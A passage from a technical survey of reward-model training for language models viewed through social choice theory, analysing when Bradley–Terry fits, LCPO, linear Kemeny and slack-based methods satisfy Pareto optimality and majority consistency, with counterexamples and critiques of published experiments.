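The violation remains after small changes to any of the feature vectors, because the fitted reward puts $c$ strictly above $c'$. The copies also don't have to be very close. With two thirds of the voters in the majority and $\delta = 1/2$, the Bradley–Terry fit still reverses the unanimous preference at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, when $c'$ is nearly half as far from $c$ as $a$ is from $b$. By $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the fit respects the preference.

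The voters may also care a great deal about the reversed pair. The vector $(1, 100)$ gives the larger group the same ranking as $(1, 3)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/2$, a voter with that vector sees a gap of 4.9 between $c'$ and $c$ but only 1 between $a$ and $b$. Rankings don't include the sizes of these gaps, and training reverses the preference with either vector.

The proofs also rely on disagreement, which is common in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. The paper attributes most of this disagreement to matters such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts rather than to annotators' mistakes. Still, disagreement at these rates is far from the nearly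 total opposition in the proofs, and less disagreement leaves a larger budget for the remaining comparisons.

Violations of PO also seem to depend on the mix of lengths and directions in the data, since Hollender and Kraiczy recover PO for linear rewards when the comparisons all have the same length and cover every direction uniformly. Real comparisons are unlikely to be that regular. On rankings from a deliberation experiment, Nasipuri and colleagues found that a linear Bradley–Terry reward on frozen embeddings reversed about 2 percent of unanimous preferences, which suggests that violations occur outside constructed examples but are not the usual outcome.

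### Evidence from neural reward models

Training the embedding along with the final layer could move $c'$ away from $c$. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, give a reason to expect this to happen slowly. They study the size of the change that each comparison makes to the model's parameters. For the final layer, it is

$$\big(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big)\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert,$$

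where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are their embeddings. The first factor measures how wrong the model is, and the second is the distance between the two responses. If the embedding varies smoothly enough with the parameters, the distance also limits the change to the rest of the network. A pair with nearly identical embeddings therefore has little effect on training, even if the model ranks it wrongly.

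Xie and colleagues confirmed the pattern by grouping pairs on which a model was about equally wrong. Within each group, the more distant pairs produced larger updates. The closest pairs tended to come from reasoning problems, where a correct solution and a wrong one may differ by a single step. People who check both solutions would agree about which is better, so the difference can matter even when the embeddings are close.

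Their remedy, NormBT, weights each comparison in inverse proportion to the distance between its two embeddings. They tested it with two base models, of about 2 and 3 billion parameters, and two training datasets. Accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four cases. In the case they examined most closely, the gains were clearest on pairs whose embeddings were close together.

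The same weighting repairs the six-candidate example for some values of $\delta$ but not others. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $\delta = 1/2$, weighting by inverse distance moves the optimum to about $(0.20, 0.64)$, which puts $c'$ above $c$. When $\delta = 0.1$, the optimum is about $(0.35, 0.26)$, and $c$ stays above $c'$. The optimum can violate a unanimous preference even when that pair of candidates has as much influence as any other, if satisfying the preference would require a large change to the other gaps.

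Xie and colleagues compare the models' choices with benchmark labels, not with the unanimous judgments of a group. Zhang and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing the axioms, because they separate pairs by how far annotators agreed. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. On pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the models gave the response they scored higher an average probability of 67 to 79 percent. This figure measures the models' confidence, so it doesn't show how often they scored the response that annotators had rejected higher than the majority's choice.

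Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small reward gaps identify the pairs that divide annotators. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Similarly, in the six-candidate example, the only pair without disagreement has the smallest gap. The low scores could have other causes, however. A model may be unable to tell from the text which responses will divide people.

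A direct test of PO would need several judgments of each pair in the training data. Researchers could then count how many unanimous preferences the trained model reverses. Errors on new pairs are weaker evidence, because a model can misjudge an unfamiliar response even if it learned from a single annotator. To connect the reversals to the theorem, researchers would also have to check whether they are concentrated among pairs with similar embeddings and become rarer when the model trains on judgments from people who agree about the other pairs.

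## Voting rules adapted to linear rewards

Linear Bradley–Terry training fails both axioms partly because disputed pairs limit the size of $\theta$. Training on majority labels removes the disputes and, with linear rewards, restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. A rule that guarantees both also needs information about which preferences are unanimous.

### Training on majority labels

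Ge and colleagues study the rule that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} \mathbb{1}\big[w_{a \succ b} > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\; \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where the indicator is 1 if a majority prefers $a$ to $b$ and 0 otherwise. They prove that the rule satisfies PMC if $\ell$ never decreases and can fall below $\ell(0)$. The loss doesn't even have to be convex.

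To see why, suppose a majority ranking exists and some $\theta$ produces it. Multiplying $\theta$ by ever larger numbers widens every reward gap in the direction the majority prefers, so the loss on every pair approaches its lowest possible value. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority preference, which makes the loss on that pair at least $\ell(0)$. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the majority ranking can bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero, while every other ranking has a total loss of at least $\ln 2$.

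In the six-candidate instance on which ordinary training fails, the rule therefore returns the majority ranking, though this may require a very long parameter vector. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/2$, the vector $(1, 3)$ gives the right order but separates $c'$ from $c$ by only 0.05. Multiplying it by 20 widens that gap to 1 and the gap between $a$ and $c$ to 100. Any limit on the size of $\theta$ can therefore leave $c$ above $c'$.

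If no linear reward matches all the majority preferences, for example because they form a cycle, the loss cannot approach its minimum in this way. Pairwise majority consistency then requires nothing, but Pareto optimality still applies.

### Why every majority-only rule fails Pareto optimality

A majority label is the same whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 5 to 0. In ordinary voting, a rule that uses only majority labels can still satisfy Pareto optimality, as Copeland's rule does. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only majority labels can satisfy Pareto optimality if its output has to come from a linear reward.

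Their proof uses nine candidates and four features. For each feature $i$ from 1 to 4, candidate $c_i^+$ has the value 1 on that feature, candidate $c_i^-$ has the value −1, and both have 0 on the other features. The ninth candidate, $c^*$, lies at $(1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5)$. No linear reward can put $c^*$ first, for the same reason that none can put $a^*$ first in the seven-candidate example.

All the voters have rankings of one type, which four digits can describe. A voter of type 2134 submits

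$$c_2^+ \succ c^* \succ c_1^+ \succ c_3^+ \succ c_4^+ \succ c_4^- \succ c_3^- \succ c_1^- \succ c_2^-.$$

The digits give the order of the positive candidates, $c^*$ always comes second, and the negative candidates follow in reverse order. Such rankings are feasible because a voter can give weight 1 to the favourite feature and weights $3\varepsilon$, $2\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to the others, for a small $\varepsilon$.

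Now consider four profiles of five voters:

| Candidate that nobody ranks first | Voters |
|---|---|
| $c_1^+$ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| $c_2^+$ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| $c_3^+$ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| $c_4^+$ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

All four have the same majority graph. Candidate $c^*$ beats every other candidate, and each positive candidate beats each negative one. Among the positive candidates, $c_1^+$ beats $c_2^+$ and $c_3^+$, $c_2^+$ beats $c_3^+$ and $c_4^+$, $c_3^+$ beats $c_4^+$, and $c_4^+$ beats $c_1^+$. Among the negative candidates, these results are reversed.

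A majority-only rule must return the same ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking must place some candidate above $c^*$. If it places $c_1^+$ above $c^*$, the rule violates PO on the first profile, where nobody ranks $c_1^+$ first and everybody ranks $c^*$ second, so all five voters prefer $c^*$ to $c_1^+$. The same argument applies to $c_2^+$, $c_3^+$ and $c_4^+$ on the other three profiles. If the ranking places a negative candidate above $c^*$, the rule violates PO on every profile.

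In the main text of their paper, Ge and colleagues mistakenly remark that the profile in this proof has an infeasible majority ranking. It has no majority ranking, because $c_1^+$, $c_2^+$, $c_3^+$ and $c_4^+$ form a Condorcet cycle. The proof never uses a majority ranking, so the theorem is unaffected.

A smaller version of the proof does fit the remark. It uses any three of the four voter types 1234, 2134, 3124 and 4123. Whichever type is left out, the remaining three voters have the majority ranking $c^*, c_1^+, c_2^+, c_3^+, c_4^+, c_4^-, c_3^-, c_2^-, c_1^-$, which is infeasible because $c^*$ comes first. All three voters prefer $c^*$ to the candidate that the missing voter would have ranked first, but the majority graph doesn't show which candidate that is. Bradley–Terry training on these majority labels gives $c_1^+$ the highest reward, even though all three voters prefer $c^*$ to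 $c_1^+$ when their types are 2134, 3124 and 4123.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues' remedy starts from Copeland's rule. *Leximax Copeland* gives first place to the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward can rank first. With that choice fixed, it fills second place in the same way, and so on. This is still a majority-only rule, so it fails PO. *Leximax Copeland subject to PO*, or LCPO, adds the unanimous preferences as constraints:

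1. List all the unanimous preferences and compute every candidate's Copeland score.
2. For first place, go through the candidates from the highest score to the lowest. For each one, use a linear program to check whether some $\theta$ ranks it first and also respects every unanimous preference. The first candidate to pass gets the place.
3. Keep that place fixed, and fill the next one in the same way, until every candidate has a place.

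Each linear program tests whether a ranking is feasible, with one constraint for each required preference. The last program also gives a parameter vector for the finished ranking. With $m$ candidates, LCPO solves at most $m(m+1)/2$ programs, or 45 for nine candidates.

If the voters are linear, LCPO always finds someone for the next place. At the start, any voter's own $\theta$ respects all the unanimous preferences, so that voter's favourite would pass. After each step, the $\theta$ that passed the last test ranks some remaining candidate next, and that candidate would pass the next test. (If two remaining candidates tie, a tiny change to $\theta$ separates them.)

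In the seven-candidate example, the majority ranking is $a^*, c_1^+, c_2^+, c_3^+, c_3^-, c_2^-, c_1^-$, so the Copeland scores run from 6 for $a^*$ down to 0 for $c_1^-$. Twelve preferences are unanimous, since every voter ranks $a^*$ and the three positive candidates above the three negative ones. LCPO tests $a^*$ for first place, but it fails the linear program's test. LCPO then tests $c_1^+$, which passes because voter 1 ranks it first, and places $a^*$ second. The rest of voter 1's ranking follows the Copeland scores, so voter 1's parameter vector passes every later test. LCPO therefore returns voter 1's ranking, which contradicts only the majority preference for $a^*$ over $c_1^+$.

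The unanimity constraints make no difference there, but they do for the three voters 2134, 3124 and 4123. Candidate $c^*$ again has the highest score and cannot come first. Leximax Copeland would move on to $c_1^+$. LCPO cannot put $c_1^+$ first, because all three voters prefer $c^*$ to it, so it puts $c_2^+$ first. The final output is the ranking of voter 2134. Respecting the unanimous preference therefore places $c_2^+$ above $c_1^+$, although two of the three voters prefer $c_1^+$.

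One ballot can remove such a constraint. Suppose there are 33 voters of each of those three types, and one voter of type 1234 joins them. Of the 100 voters, 99 prefer $c^*$ to $c_1^+$, but the preference is no longer unanimous, so LCPO ranks $c_1^+$ first. The new voter has replaced a winner that 33 people ranked first with one that nobody else ranked first. The result isn't obviously worse, because 67 of the 100 voters prefer the new winner to the old one. But an annotator could cause the same change by mistake.

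### Why LCPO satisfies the axioms

PO holds because every test includes all the unanimous preferences.

LCPO satisfies PMC because it returns the majority ranking whenever the profile has a feasible one. Copeland scores strictly decrease down the majority ranking, and the ranking respects every unanimous preference. The remaining candidate with the highest score therefore passes the test at every position.

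To see that LCPO satisfies majority consistency, suppose more than half the voters rank $a$ first. Then $a$ beats every other candidate head to head, so LCPO tests it first. If those voters' rankings come from linear rewards, $a$ passes, because each of their rankings is feasible and agrees with every unanimous preference. LCPO does not rank every Condorcet winner first, since no linear reward can rank the Condorcet winners $a^*$ and $c^*$ first.

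Ge and colleagues also prove *winner monotonicity*, which means that if $a$ comes first in the output and a voter moves $a$ up, $a$ still comes first. The change cannot lower $a$'s Copeland score or raise any other candidate's, so no candidate overtakes $a$ in the order of testing. No candidate was unanimously preferred to $a$ before the change, because $a$ came first, and the only new unanimous preferences are for $a$ over other candidates. Any $\theta$ that ranks $a$ first meets these new constraints, and they cannot make a candidate that failed the test for first place pass it.

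### Kemeny and plurality with linear rewards

Kemeny's rule is easier to adapt. *Linear Kemeny* returns the feasible ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. This count is not a convex loss, so the theorem about convex losses doesn't apply.

Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC and *separability* for the same reasons as ordinary Kemeny. Separability, the basic form of consistency, means that if the rule produces the same ranking for two groups of voters, it also produces that ranking for the merged group.

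Linear Kemeny fails Pareto optimality. Ordinary Kemeny can always correct a reversed unanimous preference by swapping the two candidates, but there may be no linear reward that produces the swapped ranking. The nearest feasible ranking that restores the unanimous preference may reverse many other pairs.

Ge and colleagues' counterexample has 20 candidates, seven features and six voters. Candidate 1 ranks above candidate 2 exactly when $\theta_1 > \theta_2$. Candidate 4 lies halfway between candidates 3 and 5, and the three are ranked 3, 4, 5 when $\theta_2 > \theta_3$ and in reverse order otherwise. Five more groups of three work the same way for $\theta_3 > \theta_4$ and so on, ending with $\theta_7 > \theta_1$. These seven inequalities form a cycle, so no $\theta$ satisfies them all, and every feasible ranking reverses either candidates 1 and 2 or at least one group of three. Each voter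 ranks candidate 1 above candidate 2 and reverses exactly one of the six groups of three, a different one for each voter. The voters agree on everything else.

| Group that the output reverses | Votes contradicted there | Votes contradicted elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates 1 and 2 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| One group of three | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Reversing a group of three contradicts five voters on three pairs, while reversing candidates 1 and 2 contradicts six voters on one pair. Linear Kemeny therefore puts candidate 2 first, although all six voters rank candidate 1 first. This violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

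Adding the unanimous preferences as constraints restores PO. It also preserves PMC, because a majority ranking already contains every unanimous preference, but the rule loses separability. For the six voters above, *linear Kemeny subject to PO* has to reverse a group of three candidates, and all six choices tie at 30 contradicted pairwise votes. Suppose it returns the ranking that reverses candidates 3, 4 and 5. In a second group of voters, two submit that same ranking and a third reverses only candidates 1 and 2. The rule returns the two voters' ranking, since it contradicts 4 pairwise votes and the third voter's contradicts 8. When the two groups of voters merge, the third voter's preference for candidate 2 over candidate 1 removes the constraint on that pair. The ranking returned for both groups now contradicts 34 pairwise votes, while the one that reverses only candidates 1 and 2 contradicts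 32. The rule therefore returns the latter, which puts candidate 2 first even though eight of the nine voters prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2.

LCPO isn't separable either, because Copeland's rule isn't. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven candidates and two groups, of five and three voters. In the first group, $b$ beats $a$ by 4 votes to 1, but $a$ has five pairwise wins and $b$ has four. In the second group, $a$ has six wins and $b$ has five. Copeland's rule gives both groups the same ranking, with $a$ first and $b$ second. In the merged group, $b$ beats every other candidate and comes first. If each candidate has a feature of its own, every ranking is feasible and LCPO gives the same results.

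*Leximax plurality* fills the places as leximax Copeland does but orders the candidates by their number of first-place votes. The candidate with the most first-place votes can always come first, because some voter's feasible ranking puts it there, so the rule satisfies majority consistency. It is also separable. Suppose two groups of voters both give $a$ the same place, and some remaining candidate has more first-place votes than $a$ in the merged group. That candidate must have had more than $a$ in at least one of the groups, where the rule tested it for that place and found it infeasible. It remains infeasible after the merger, because feasibility depends only on the features. This argument fails for a "subject to PO" rule, because which candidates can take a place then also depends on the votes.

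Ge and colleagues don't say whether leximax plurality satisfies PO or PMC, but it fails both. It fails PMC because plurality does when every ranking is feasible. For PO, put $c$, $d$ and $e$ at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, $a$ at $(-1,-1,-1)$ and $b$ at $(0,0,-3)$. Then

$$r(b) - r(a) = r(c) + r(d) - 2r(e),$$

so $a$ ranks above $b$ only if $e$ scores higher than the average of $c$ and $d$. Two voters with $\theta = (3, 0, 2)$ submit $cedab$, and one with $\theta = (0, 3, 2)$ submits $decab$. All three prefer $a$ to $b$. Leximax plurality puts $c$ first and $d$ second, which leaves $e$ below both and forces $b$ above $a$.

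The table compares the four rules. An asterisk marks an answer that Ge and colleagues leave open and that follows from the arguments above.

| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPO | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear Kemeny | no | yes | no | yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | yes | yes* | no | no |
| Leximax plurality | no* | no* | yes | yes |

None of the four rules satisfies every axiom, and Ge and colleagues leave open which combinations of axioms a linear rule can achieve. LCPO is also easier to compute than the two Kemeny rules. The number of linear programs it requires grows with the square of the number of candidates, whereas the only algorithm Ge and colleagues offer for linear Kemeny has to score every ranking and check whether it is feasible.

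### A simulation with noisy comparisons

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compared LCPO with linear Bradley–Terry training on the six-candidate instance, using $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 2$. Sixty percent of the simulated voters had the parameter vector $(1, 1)$ and the rest had $(-1, 0)$. When $\delta$ is greater than 1, the vector $(1, 1)$ ranks $c'$ above $c$, so this choice avoids the slip in the published proof. The voters compared every pair of candidates and made random errors according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Rawat ran seven sample sizes, from 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair, with thirty random seeds each.

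At 2,000 comparisons per pair, Bradley–Terry training violated both PO and PMC in all thirty runs. Its violation rates rose with the sample size, as the theorem would suggest, because more data bring the fit closer to an optimum that is wrong. LCPO did not violate PO at any sample size, and it did not violate PMC with 100 or more comparisons per pair.

LCPO's perfect record on PO is less impressive than it looks. Rawat sets the noise scale to 50, which presumably multiplies the reward gaps in the Bradley–Terry formula. Both kinds of voter prefer $c'$ to $c$ by only 0.01, so each would choose $c'$ with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 62 percent. Pooled labels like these look the same as labels from a divided population, so no rule could infer from them that the preference is unanimous. Rawat says that LCPO satisfies PO by construction, so the simulation probably supplied the unanimous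 preference directly.

The PMC result is more informative. Under the same interpretation of the noise, only about 52 percent of the labels would favour $a$ over $a'$, and a sample of 100 comparisons often shows the wrong majority when the margin is that narrow. LCPO can correct that sampling error here because it is limited to feasible rankings. To come first, $a'$ would have to beat $a$, which requires $\theta_1 < 0$, and $b'$, which requires $\theta_1 > 0$. The linear program therefore rejects $a'$, and LCPO moves on.

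Rawat also recorded the smaller group's utility for the top-ranked candidate, which was −2 under both methods because both put that group's last choice, $a$, first. LCPO had to rank $a$ first, since PMC requires a rule to return the majority ranking, which begins with $a$. LCPO corrected the order of $c'$ and $c$ but did not help the 40 percent in the smaller group. The simulation uses a single instance on which Bradley–Terry training is known to fail, so it doesn't show how often LCPO would improve on ordinary training.

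### Data and computation

Ge and colleagues point out that LCPO doesn't need complete rankings, only the direction of each majority and the list of unanimous preferences, and they suggest estimating both by sampling. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) explains that complete rankings are unrealistic because the voters may be all the users of an AI system, the possible outputs are practically unlimited, and preferences between responses depend on the prompt.

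A small sample can identify a clear majority, but a close one takes many more labels. If the population splits 51 to 49 on a pair, a developer needs almost 7,000 independent labels to have a 95 percent chance of finding the right majority. No sample can establish unanimity. If 2 percent of people disagree with the rest, a sample of 50 contains no dissenter 36 percent of the time, and LCPO then treats the majority's preference as a constraint it must satisfy. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous, and LCPO returns a ranking only if some linear reward reproduces every label.

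Ge and colleagues also suggest fitting a separate parameter vector to each voter's comparisons and running LCPO on the rankings they imply. These rankings are complete and linear by construction, so LCPO always returns a result. But each voter has to answer enough questions to estimate a vector that may have hundreds of entries, and any errors in it carry over to the pairwise majorities.

Without such a step, LCPO can fail to return anything. Nasipuri and colleagues note that it cannot fill even first place if no single $\theta$ respects all the unanimous preferences. Linear voters rule this out, but it is enough for the preferences that everyone shares to be compatible with a linear reward. A large and varied group shares few preferences, so the risk is greatest with a handful of voters, such as three written principles.

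The number of linear programs also becomes a problem when there are many candidates. Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment with 500 questions has 2,000 candidates, so LCPO could need about two million programs, each containing every unanimous preference.

The guarantee is also weaker with many prompts. Ge and colleagues treat each prompt-response pair as one candidate, so a complete ranking also compares responses to different prompts. Annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, and the proof of PMC then no longer works. Suppose majorities prefer $a_1$ to $b_1$ for one prompt and $a_2$ to $b_2$ for another, and the features of $b_2$ lie halfway between those of $a_1$ and $a_2$. A linear reward that ranks $a_2$ above $a_1$ and $a_1$ above $b_1$ agrees with both majorities. But $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie with one win each, and if the tie-break puts $a_1$ first, $b_2$ must rank above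 $a_2$, against the majority, because its reward is the average of those of $a_1$ and $a_2$.

### Responses that nobody has ranked

LCPO's guarantees don't extend to responses outside the data, because its output is a ranking and many parameter vectors produce the same one. In the seven-candidate example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both $(1, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0.02, 0.01)$ give the ranking that LCPO returns. Suppose there are two new responses, $x$ at $(0, 0.5, 0)$ and $y$ at $(0.05, 0, 0)$. All three voters would prefer $x$. The first vector also ranks $x$ higher, with a reward of 0.1 against 0.05 for $y$. The second ranks $y$ higher, because it reduces the reward of $x$ to 0.01 and leaves that of $y$ at 0.05. LCPO does not distinguish between the two vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that an axiom for reward models should cover comparisons like this one, since the purpose of these models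 is to score new responses.

A better way of choosing $\theta$ would help in that example, but sometimes no choice is good enough. Suppose there are three voters, and each cares about only one feature and wants more of it. The candidates are:

| Candidate | Features | Voters who prefer it to $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | (−3, 1.2, 1.2) | 2 and 3 |
| $q$ | (1.1, −3, 1.1) | 1 and 3 |
| $s$ | (1, 1, −3) | 1 and 2 |
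| $o$ | (0, 0, 0) | |

The majority ranking is $p, q, s, o$. This ranking is feasible because four candidates in general position with three features can have any ranking. PMC therefore requires it, and LCPO returns it. The rewards of $p$, $q$ and $s$ are then all positive, so their sum is positive. But the features of these three candidates add up to $(-0.9, -0.8, -0.7)$. A new response $u$ at $(0.9, 0.8, 0.7)$ therefore has a negative reward and ranks below $o$, although it is better than $o$ on every feature and all three voters would prefer it.

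Every linear reward that satisfies PMC on these four candidates makes this mistake. If the annotators had also ranked $u$, the majority ranking would have been infeasible. LCPO would have ranked $u$ above $o$ and violated at least one of the majority preferences for $p$, $q$ and $s$ over $o$.

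## Relaxing the reward model or changing the data

LCPO replaces the training loss with a voting rule and returns a result only if some linear reward respects every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues (2026) instead let the reward differ from a linear function by a separate amount for each candidate. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) keep the linear reward and the usual loss but change the comparisons used for training.

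### A correction for each candidate

Nasipuri and colleagues define the reward of candidate $c$ as

$$r(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle + s_c,$$

where the *slack* $s_c$ is a number that belongs to $c$ alone. With slack, every ranking is possible. For the candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, no linear reward produces $bca$. But $\theta = 1$ with a slack of 1.001 for $b$ gives rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2, which do.

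Unlimited slack would make the features irrelevant, so the method looks for the smallest total. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of preferences that the reward must respect, and let $\eta > 0$ be the gap required for each. The method solves

$$\min_{\theta,\, s} \; \sum_c |s_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle + s_a - s_b \geq \eta \;\text{ for every preference } a \succ b \text{ in } \mathcal{P},$$

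with every entry of $\theta$ between −1 and 1. To make the objective linear, the program replaces each $|s_c|$ with a new variable $t_c$ and requires $-t_c \leq s_c \leq t_c$. The result is a single linear program with $d + 2m$ variables, whereas LCPO may need a separate program for each candidate it tests.

If the majority preferences contain no cycle, $\mathcal{P}$ includes all of them. Every unanimous preference is also a majority preference, so any solution satisfies both PO and PMC.

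If the majority preferences form a cycle, the simplest option is to keep only the unanimous preferences. This satisfies both axioms, but it discards every non-unanimous majority preference even if the only cycle is among three poor responses, and a Condorcet winner might not come first. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore sort the candidates by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drop a majority preference only if it favours a later candidate over an earlier one. The remaining preferences all favour the earlier candidate, so they cannot form a cycle.

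This step never drops a unanimous preference, because a candidate that everyone prefers to another has fewer losses. Copeland's rule satisfies PO for much the same reason. A Condorcet winner has no losses, so it comes first and keeps all its victories. For the rankings $abcd$, $acdb$ and $dbca$, where PO and PMC together allow $a$ to come last, the program puts $a$ first.

The paper's claim that the method needs no assumptions about the voters or how developers collected the comparisons is slightly too strong. If different annotators label different pairs, the unanimous preferences can form a cycle, and then no reward of any kind meets the constraints. Complete rankings of the responses to each prompt prevent this.

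### How much slack the axioms require

The total slack needed is at most $\eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$, or $20\eta$ for nine candidates. This much is enough even if the features are ignored by setting $\theta = 0$, because the candidates' slacks can be spaced at intervals of $\eta$ around zero, in the order of any ranking that agrees with $\mathcal{P}$. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that need at least half this much. In these cases, every voter submits the same ranking, and the candidates are so close together that no permitted $\theta$ can separate any two by more than $\eta/2$.

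The paper concludes that the total slack stays below a constant if $\eta$ is at most of order $1/m^2$. But the developer chooses $\eta$, and halving it at least halves the slack needed, because $\theta$ and all the slacks can shrink in the same proportion. For the ranking $bca$ on the line, the least possible total is $1.5\eta$, so the developer can make the violation of linearity look arbitrarily small by reducing $\eta$. Comparing this total with the total for $\theta = 0$, which is $2\eta$ here, is more informative.

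Positive slack also doesn't prove that no linear reward can satisfy the required preferences. Suppose one voter prefers a candidate at 0.0001 to a candidate at 0, and $\eta = 0.001$. Setting $\theta = 1$ ranks them correctly, but the gap is ten times too small, so the program adds slack of 0.0009. This happens because $\theta$ is limited. Without the limit, the slack would be zero exactly when some linear reward satisfies all the required preferences.

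### The linear part on its own

The program computes slack only for the candidates in its data, so a developer has to score new responses with $\theta$ alone. The guarantees do not extend to $\theta$ without the slack.

Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and four candidates, $c_1$ to $c_4$, at −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a line. The voter's ranking is $c_3, c_2, c_4, c_1$. With $\eta = 1$, the total slack is smallest, about 3.03, at $\theta \approx -0.016$. Without the slack, this $\theta$ reverses four of the voter's six pairwise preferences, while any positive $\theta$ reverses only two. The minimum is at a negative $\theta$ because $c_4$ is so far from the others that a tiny negative value puts it a full unit below $c_2$, which reduces the total slack.

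To improve $\theta$, the paper adds a penalty for each required preference that the linear part fails to satisfy by the margin $\eta$. If the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, the program first minimises the number of such failures and only then the slack. Counting failures requires variables that are either 0 or 1, which makes the program hard to solve. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore replace the count with the total shortfall,

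$$\min_{\theta,\, s} \; \sum_c |s_c| + \lambda \sum_{(a,b) \in \mathcal{P}} \max\big(0,\; \eta - \langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle\big),$$

under the same constraints. In the example, $\lambda = 30$ moves $\theta$ to about 0.016. The linear part now reverses two preferences, and the slack rises to 4.95.

The total slack stays bounded however large $\lambda$ is. If $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the features of two candidates in $\mathcal{P}$, a permitted $\theta$ can put the wrong candidate ahead by at most $\Delta\sqrt{d}$. Spacing the slacks at intervals of $\eta + \Delta\sqrt{d}$ always corrects the order, so the total slack never exceeds $(\eta + \Delta\sqrt{d})\lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$.

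The shortfall term is a hinge loss on majority labels. Its total can fall even when the number of reversed preferences rises, because one large shortfall can add as much to the total as many small ones. In the six-candidate example where Bradley–Terry training fails, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/2$, the method succeeds if $\eta$ is at most 0.025, because $\theta = (0.25, 1)$ then produces the majority ranking with no slack. With $\eta = 1$ and a large $\lambda$, however, the method returns $\theta = (1, 1)$, which ranks $c$ above $c'$ although every voter prefers $c'$.

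No choice of $\lambda$ can guarantee PO for the linear part. The set $\mathcal{P}$ depends only on which candidate wins each majority contest, so choosing $\theta$ this way is a majority-only rule. Ge and colleagues proved that every such rule fails PO when its output must be linear. Their theorem doesn't apply to the reward with slack because that reward isn't linear.

### A test on deliberation data

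Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups find common ground. PrefLib, an online library of preference data, describes 2,710 elections from this project. In each, five participants gave their opinions on a topic, a language model wrote four statements combining those opinions, and the participants ranked the statements.

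For each trial, the researchers sampled 500 elections, which gave them 2,000 candidates. A frozen text-embedding model turned each question and statement into 768 features. They set $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and counted how many of the preferences in $\mathcal{P}$ the linear part reversed:

| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
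| Least slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The penalised program reversed 16.12 percentage points fewer preferences than linear Bradley–Terry, a relative reduction of about 92 percent. The figures also imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, so PO applies to a substantial share of pairs in groups of five. The penalised program reversed roughly three unanimous preferences per trial, compared with roughly 17 for Bradley–Terry.

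The program that minimises slack alone had a total slack of about 0.002. With $\theta = 0$, the 500 elections would need at most 0.02, so by this measure the features reduced the slack by about nine tenths.

But Nasipuri and colleagues held out no candidates, and they counted violations on the same preferences they used to fit $\theta$. A $\theta$ with 768 adjustable entries can fit many accidental features of 2,000 statements, so a low count doesn't show that it would respect the preferences of a new group.

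Further experiments in the paper give reason for concern. The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce the number of features while keeping 500 questions:

| Features | Penalised: all | Penalised: unanimous | Bradley–Terry: all | Bradley–Terry: unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 9.26% | 25.71% | 8.34% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 8.04% | 23.91% | 6.29% |
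| 500 | 13.31% | 5.07% | 20.50% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 0.44% | 17.51% | 2.24% |

PCA discards the directions in which the statements vary least. Yet cutting the features from 768 to 500 increased the penalised program's violations almost tenfold, while Bradley–Terry's rose by only about a sixth. So the program's advantage depends heavily on small differences between statements, as one would expect if it were overfitting. Fitting $\theta$ to some elections and counting violations on others would show whether it is.

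With 500 or fewer features, Bradley–Terry also reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the penalised program, plausibly because its loss gives a five-to-nil vote more influence than a three-to-two vote, whereas the program treats every majority alike. A developer who cares more about PO than PMC might therefore do better to penalise shortfalls on unanimous preferences more heavily.

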